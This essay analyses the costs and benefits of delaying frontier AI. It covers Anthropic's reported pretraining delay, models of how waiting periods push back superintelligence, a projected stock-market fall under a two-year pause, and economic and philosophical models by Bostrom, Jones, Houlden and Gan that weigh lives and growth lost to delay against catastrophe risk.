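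On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to secure the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. He would postpone the training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to work such as alignment. Neither change affected the models already on sale.

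Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half the lead. The public loses much less, because anyone who wants a better model in the meantime may be able to buy one from that rival.

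### How six weeks becomes three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay will put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic can keep testing better training methods on smaller models during the delay, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the November run would have.

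The waiting period may matter more. Anthropic has said it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such a waiting period would delay superintelligence, or AI far smarter than people. It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

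| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
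| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up, whereas the training delay happens only once. These effects are larger for later milestones, because developers go through more waiting periods before reaching superintelligence than before reaching automated research.

Each wait still delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple formula shows how this works, as long as the waits don't overlap:

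**delay per model = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)**

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait for a new model, researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with it, so they lose 20 days. Over six such waits, they would lose 120 days. If each new model made research only 1.1 times as fast, they would lose about five days per wait and about a month over six.

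A waiting period therefore has the greatest effect when AI is doing most to speed up its own development. That may already be happening. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

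All these dates depend heavily on modeling assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model. It predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if AI quickly gets better at judging which research results will matter in real use, or by February 2029 if it improves more slowly. Changing that one assumption moves the date by 20 months, nearly five times as long as the 60-day wait delays superintelligence.

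### What a short delay is worth

A brief delay to AI delays its benefits only briefly. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, delaying everything about AI by a year would lower American GDP at the start of 2030 by about 3.3 per cent. In proportion, a 126-day delay would lower it by 1.1 per cent, a 37-day delay by 0.3 per cent and a three-day delay by about 0.03 per cent. These figures are probably too high for a waiting period, because it restricts only the use of a new model for AI research. The company could still sell the model to hospitals or software firms straight away.

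A six-week slowdown might improve safety even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anthropic mainly wanted better security in place before it trained the next model, and six weeks might be enough for that.

Amodei hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year. Anyone who thinks safety research needs several years would have to accept much stronger limits and forgo much more of AI's benefits.

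### A two-year pause and the stock market

In May 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor published a model of what a long pause would do to share prices. In it, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed. Companies cut spending on training by 90 per cent, but people run existing AI models more because computing is cheaper. After 2030, AI improves at half the speed it would have without regulation.

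With these assumptions, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, immediately falls by 27.8 per cent. The model divides the stock market as follows:

| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | $3tn | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | $8tn | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Makers of AI applications | $4tn | 43.6% | 34.1% |
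| Large cloud companies | $22tn | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Companies outside AI | $35tn | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| All | $72tn | 27.8% | 17.6% |

Bayesian Investor expects markets to overreact to a pause at first, and companies outside AI to recover almost completely within a year. Bayesian Investor also expects the pause to keep interest rates at about 7 per cent in 2029, instead of 11 per cent without it.

The model's "training dependence" setting comes close to the question of separability. It is the share of AI's near-term economic value that requires new frontier training runs. The index falls by 22.2 per cent if that share is 25 per cent, 27.8 per cent if it is 50 per cent, and 31.2 per cent if it is 80 per cent. So the index would fall by more than a fifth even if existing models could provide three-quarters of AI's near-term value. Also varying how central AI is to economic growth widens the range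 to between 18.9 and 35.9 per cent.

The length of the pause makes little difference. A one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 per cent and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent. Much of the loss comes from investors expecting slower progress after the pause. In the model, AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. If revenue with the pause grew at the unrestrained rate from 2030 onwards, it would reach about $101 trillion, so slower progress after the pause accounts for about $75 trillion of the gap.

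These revenues depend on economic growth rising to 30 per cent a year by 2040. If growth rose steadily to that rate from 2 per cent in 2025, the economy would become ten times as large in 15 years, compared with an increase of about a third at a constant 2 per cent. Bayesian Investor assumed accelerating growth mainly to reflect what markets might believe in 2028. Investors would have to change their minds quickly, because American productivity grew by only 2.1 per cent in the latest year. The blogger tests several other assumptions but gives no result for growth staying near its present rate, in which case investors would have much less to lose.

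The model's results are also hard to reconcile. They include an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, nearly 12 times the value of the entire index before the pause, yet the index loses only $20 trillion. The blogger must have made some further adjustment to get from the first figure to the second, and the headline figure may depend heavily on how that was done.

A simpler calculation gives a smaller fall. If a pause only delayed AI companies' profits by two years, and investors discounted future profits by 10 per cent a year, those companies would lose about 17 per cent of their value (1 − 1/1.1²). They make up about half of the index in the model, so the index would fall by about 9 per cent. This leaves out panic and the fear of lasting regulation, so the real fall would probably be larger. But it suggests that a believable promise to lift the limit on a fixed date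 could protect share prices. Governments couldn't make that promise if they meant the pause to last until researchers had solved a safety problem.

### Share prices and idle chips

A $20 trillion fall in share values would not mean that people had lost $20 trillion of benefits. A company's share price reflects what investors expect its owners to receive, and some of what owners lose may go to customers. Suppose a cloud company rents out a chip for $3 an hour, and the price falls to $2 because developers no longer need chips for frontier training. This shifts a dollar an hour from the owners to the customers, so the company's shares fall even though the chip does as much useful work as before.

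Share prices can also understate the loss, because they leave out most of what users gain from cheap or free AI and what patients gain from better drugs. Adding the fall in share values to the fall in future GDP would count the companies' lost profits twice.

The price of idle chips is an equally poor measure of what society loses in a pause, because a company that has already paid $30,000 for a chip doesn't have to pay again. Society loses the useful work the chips would have done. Many could run existing models instead, which would reduce that loss, but some would sit unused until demand caught up, and better chips might make them obsolete in the meantime.

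Ending the data-centre construction boom would have a fairly small direct effect on American GDP. Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised it by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is modest because most of the money goes on imports. If building stopped, foreign suppliers would lose many of those sales, and some American builders and electricians could move to other projects.

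A crash as large as Bayesian Investor predicts would do more damage. Economists often estimate that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share value they lose. If Americans own four-fifths of the index, a $20 trillion fall would cut their spending by about $480 billion a year, roughly 1.5 per cent of American output. Lower interest rates could make up for some of this, but many people might lose their jobs first, and their lost work and income would be a real cost of the pause.

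### Debt and political pressure

Debt could spread the damage to companies outside the AI industry. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products.

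Suppose a data-centre company has borrowed $8 billion against chips worth $10 billion. A pause halves the rent it can charge for them, and their value falls to $5 billion. If the company fails, its lenders could lose $3 billion, and they might then refuse loans to housebuilders and shops.

The Bank, which was not writing about a pause, thought share prices looked "stretched" and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. They could therefore also crash if those profits failed to appear, in which case a pause would bring forward some losses that investors were going to suffer anyway. But the longer companies keep borrowing, the more debt a sudden limit would put at risk. Governments that expect to need a limit could reduce the shock by announcing it early, so that companies could cancel orders before borrowing to pay for them.

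Share prices matter politically even when they are a poor measure of lost benefits. Pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in many of these companies, and anyone can buy shares in Anthropic now that it has listed. Bayesian Investor expects a pause to create moderate political pressure to weaken it, while voters' fears about jobs create pressure to keep it. If a government gave in to calls to weaken the pause after six months, the country would have suffered the crash in share prices and gained little time for safety research.

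Political pressure during a pause may also lead a government to work hard to protect share prices while doing too little to keep medical research moving. Shareholders can see their losses every day, and large companies can lobby on their behalf, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if a better model had arrived sooner.

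## How should lives and growth lost to delay be weighed against catastrophe?

A successful pause would lower the chance of catastrophe, but in the meantime some people would die who might have been saved by better AI, and most others would be poorer than they could have been. Philosophers and economists have built several models to weigh these losses against the lower risk. Their answers differ enormously, mainly because they disagree about whose lives count and how much an extra year of life or an extra dollar is worth.

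### People who don't exist yet

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) begins with an argument for speed that seems overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could one day live around each star, every century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for each second.

Yet Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put safety first. If the reachable future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of what extinction would, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. On this view, AI's benefits to date hardly matter, because even a century of them is tiny compared with the whole future.

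The argument for delay assumes that a catastrophe would leave the universe empty. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with an asteroid, which would end all civilisation on Earth. AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. A utilitarian who thought those AI systems could have good lives would have much less reason to delay.

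Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the danger of launching AGI too soon. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by only as much as another year of exposure to other dangers would add. If those dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, it is best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thinks that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

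### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs delay against catastrophe from the position of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect to live longer by launching than by never launching when:

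**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%**

The limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. No AI has yet slowed human ageing, and the trials with patients so far have found much smaller benefits.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m the present death rate (1/40 a year) and n the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Then:

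**best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]**

If the best delay comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year (r = 0.105), the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk would be down to 19 per cent, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died. Life expectancy at the start would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. After that, another year of research would cut the risk by less than 2 percentage points, while 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year.

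Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the wait. If the risk fell by 90 per cent a year, a wait of 1.7 years would be enough. If it fell by only 1 per cent a year, people would do better to launch straight away at 50 per cent risk, because so many would die before the risk fell much.

The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions if safety work still removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the second column follow from its equations.

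| Assumptions, each added to the last | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay, starting risk 50% | Best delay, starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less value than the last | 61% | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

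Discounting more than halves the 97 per cent figure. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth 18, so there is much less to gain by gambling. But discounting can also favour haste if life after launch would be much better, because impatient people want that better life sooner. The last row allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

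Adding the 3 per cent discount changes the best delays in the table by only a few years, but the effect is much larger when safety work is slow. With a starting risk of 80 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the discount lengthens the best delay from 14 years to 76.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom summarises the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of general superhuman work, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can test the real thing and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25 per cent a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause therefore often ends when one of these two faster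 periods does, after about four months or 1.3 years.

One scenario starts with a 50 per cent risk and five years to go before the system exists, during which safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year. If nobody can change those five years, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which brings the risk down to about 20 per cent. If developers could skip the five years, the best plan would be to skip them all, still pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. For people now alive, launching five years sooner would be worth the extra 6 percentage points of risk.

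This is nearly the opposite of pausing training now, and it depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is the rates of safety progress, which Bostrom chose for illustration and nobody has measured. The second is that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while researchers study it. The Hugging Face breach involved a research model that OpenAI had never released, which is some evidence against the second assumption.

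Bostrom doesn't think his models settle what governments should do. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into military projects, or become a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a leading developer pausing to use some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But when leads last only a few months, this kind of pause might not provide even the 1.3 years.

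### The old and the sick

People with little time left lose the most from a delay. The table applies Bostrom's formula to people with different life expectancies, again with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Chance of dying during a two-year pause | Best delay for that person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | None |
| 10 | 18% | 4 months |
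| 25 | 8% | 5.8 years |
| 40 | 5% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 3% | 12.7 years |

The formula gives each person a constant chance of dying, though in reality that chance rises with age. A healthy teenager and someone with advanced cancer have very different interests in delay. Many old people would accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out.

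Bostrom thinks extra concern for the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and more to gain. This conflicts with the earlier estimate that poor countries would lose a smaller share of output under a pause and so have more reason to want one. He assumes that superintelligence would lengthen everyone's life, whereas that estimate assumed that poor countries would keep adopting AI slowly. If the new treatments reached Lagos 20 years after London, many of the people he has in mind would die before they benefited.

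Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and that the real misfortune is dying before then. On that view, the young would have the stronger claim, and the best delay would be much longer. He argues that old age is unattractive today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

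### Objections to counting only the living

One reader proposed a hypothetical swap that kills 97 per cent of people now and lets the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years, yet almost everybody would find the swap monstrous. The gamble may even be worse, because the swap leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild.

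Bostrom answered that he had shown only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers match, and that the swap would make people's lives far more unequal. These distinctions are reasonable, but they also mean that no one can decide which risks to accept from life expectancy alone.

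Even a little concern for later generations would justify a much longer delay. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and much of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom doesn't discuss.

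Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he does not, all things considered, hold this view of ethics himself, and that it helps to work out one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He also points out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. They do, but a voter who would pay little to help people in the year 3000 may still care a great deal that humanity still exists then.

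### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, the economist behind the "weak links" argument, asked in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. He measures a year of life at consumption c, where today's level is 1, by:

**u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)**

The number γ sets how quickly extra income loses its value, and ū sets the value of being alive at all. Surveys suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so Jones chooses ū to make u(1) equal 6. With γ at 2, the formula is then 7 − 1/c, so a year of life can never be worth more than 7, only a sixth more than today, however rich people become. With γ at 1, the second term becomes ln c and the formula is 6 + ln c, which has no upper limit.

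In his simplest model, people can run AI for as long as they like. Each year of it raises incomes by a given percentage and carries a given risk of extinction. They should stop when:

**value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk**

In this model, people should run AI only while its annual growth rate divided by its annual extinction risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. If AI brings 10 per cent growth at a 1 per cent annual risk, the ratio is 10. How long people should run AI then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1, they should run it for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when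 the cumulative risk is about 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never switch AI on.

Jones also considers a one-time choice between deploying AI permanently and never deploying it. The next table uses a simplified version of this choice to show the highest one-off risk of extinction that one person should accept. This person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and would see incomes grow by 2 per cent a year without AI.

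| What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited income at once | Any risk short of certainty | 7% | 3% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 59% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited income, and half the death rate | Any risk short of certainty | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, replacing 10 per cent growth with infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk. Halving the death rate raises it at least fourfold, because extra years of life don't lose value in this model the way extra income does. Better evidence about productivity would therefore change these results much less than evidence that AI could make people live longer.

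In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones notes that during Covid-19 the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be worthwhile even for people who put no value on future generations, though this depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

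By the same measure, the economic loss from a short pause looks small. In the invented economy described earlier, a two-year pause that left a lasting gap in output lost 7.6 per cent of one year's output over a decade. Lowering everyone's risk of death by less than a tenth of a percentage point would offset that loss. If the pause lowered growth permanently, the ten-year loss was 22 per cent of one year's output, and the pause would need to lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points to offset it.

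### Pauses in Jones's model

Jones's simplest model assumes that there is no growth without AI and that waiting cannot make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends Jones's paper, drops both assumptions. In one case with γ close to 1, allowing for 2 per cent growth without AI cuts the optimal length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, because people no longer depend on AI for all their progress.

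Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers AI's annual risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, assuming growth of 30 per cent once AI is running. The pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 per cent in some others. It helps only if extra income keeps much of its value, and if either people discount the future little or the pause brings the larger cut in risk.

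For longer pauses, Houlden first found that waiting was seldom worthwhile unless safety improved fast. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which compared only nearby choices and could miss a better one further away. With the correction, some pause is best in more cases, so the original table should not count as evidence that pauses are seldom worthwhile. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2 per cent and risk that falls by 10 per cent for each year of waiting, a rough calculation gives a best pause of about 15 years.

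Houlden's model includes no danger during the pause and assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden says that making AI safer would take investment in safety research as well as time.

### When a month of pause pays

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a pause does the most good. The benchmark is an 18-month path, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. Following the AI Futures Project's judgement, Gan gives this path a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe without restraint. For a short pause:

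**value of a month = m × A − w**

Here m is the proportion by which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start, m is 0.086, w is 0.002 and A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.386 = 0.75). The month reduces total danger by a net 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

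Later months are worth less because, as models get stronger, w rises and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. A pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good, because it keeps a dangerous model running and comes too late to protect much. A pause that starts early can last a year.

How long a pause remains worthwhile also depends on how companies use the chips it frees. If they move those chips to safety research, the pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If they use every chip to serve customers, people get the most benefit from existing models but the least safety, because safety research goes half as fast. The limit then falls to month 14.8.

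Gan prefers an early pause, which seems to contradict Bostrom's preference for a late one. The difference comes partly from the danger of waiting, which is low at the start of Gan's path and high near the end, and partly from how well safety research carries over to later models. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the freed chips moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 per cent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the start is still the best time to pause. If, in addition, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9.

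All these figures rest on judgements. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's view that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower risk makes each month of pause less valuable, but if the risk falls by the same proportion throughout, a pause still stops being worthwhile at about month 16.

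Gan reports the loss to customers separately and doesn't convert it into lives or risk. In the cheapest plan that keeps the danger under a monthly ceiling and finishes within a year of the original date, companies do only safety research for seven and a half months. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but 52 per cent over the first two.

### Where AI's gains enter the models

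Larger benefits strengthen the case for haste in some of these models and hardly affect it in others.

| Model | Where benefits enter | Effect of better evidence that they are large |
|---|---|---|
| "Astronomical Waste" | The size of the far future | Almost none, because reducing extinction risk still comes first |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Death rates and quality of life, before and after launch | A higher acceptable risk, but little change in the best delay |
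| Jones, 2024 | Growth and death rates | Large if AI lengthens lives or γ is near 1, small otherwise |
| Houlden | Growth with and without the new AI | Depends on whether the growth needs the new AI |
| Gan | The value of services to customers | A higher price for safety, with the same effect on risk |

In Bostrom's formula, doubling the 1,400 years shortens the best delay in the main example only from 9.4 years to 9.2, because people who survive a successful launch already gain so much that gaining more hardly affects when to launch. Medical progress before launch has a larger effect, and it lengthens the best delay. If existing models and narrow tools raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50, the best delay would grow to 11.2 years, because fewer people would die waiting. Under this formula, a new cancer treatment from an existing AI model is therefore a reason to wait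 longer, even though it also shows what AI can do for medicine.

Similarly, in Houlden's version of Jones's model, growth that continues during a pause weakens the case for taking risks with new AI models.

Suppose that AI will eventually halve the world's death rate, saving about 31 million lives a year. The number of deaths caused by a two-year pause would depend on how long it delayed the necessary treatments. If they need a model that nobody has built, and would arrive exactly two years late, the pause would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. It would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. If existing models could do enough of the work that the treatments came only one year late, the required reduction would be about 0.4 points, and if clinical trials were the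 bottleneck, it would be close to zero.
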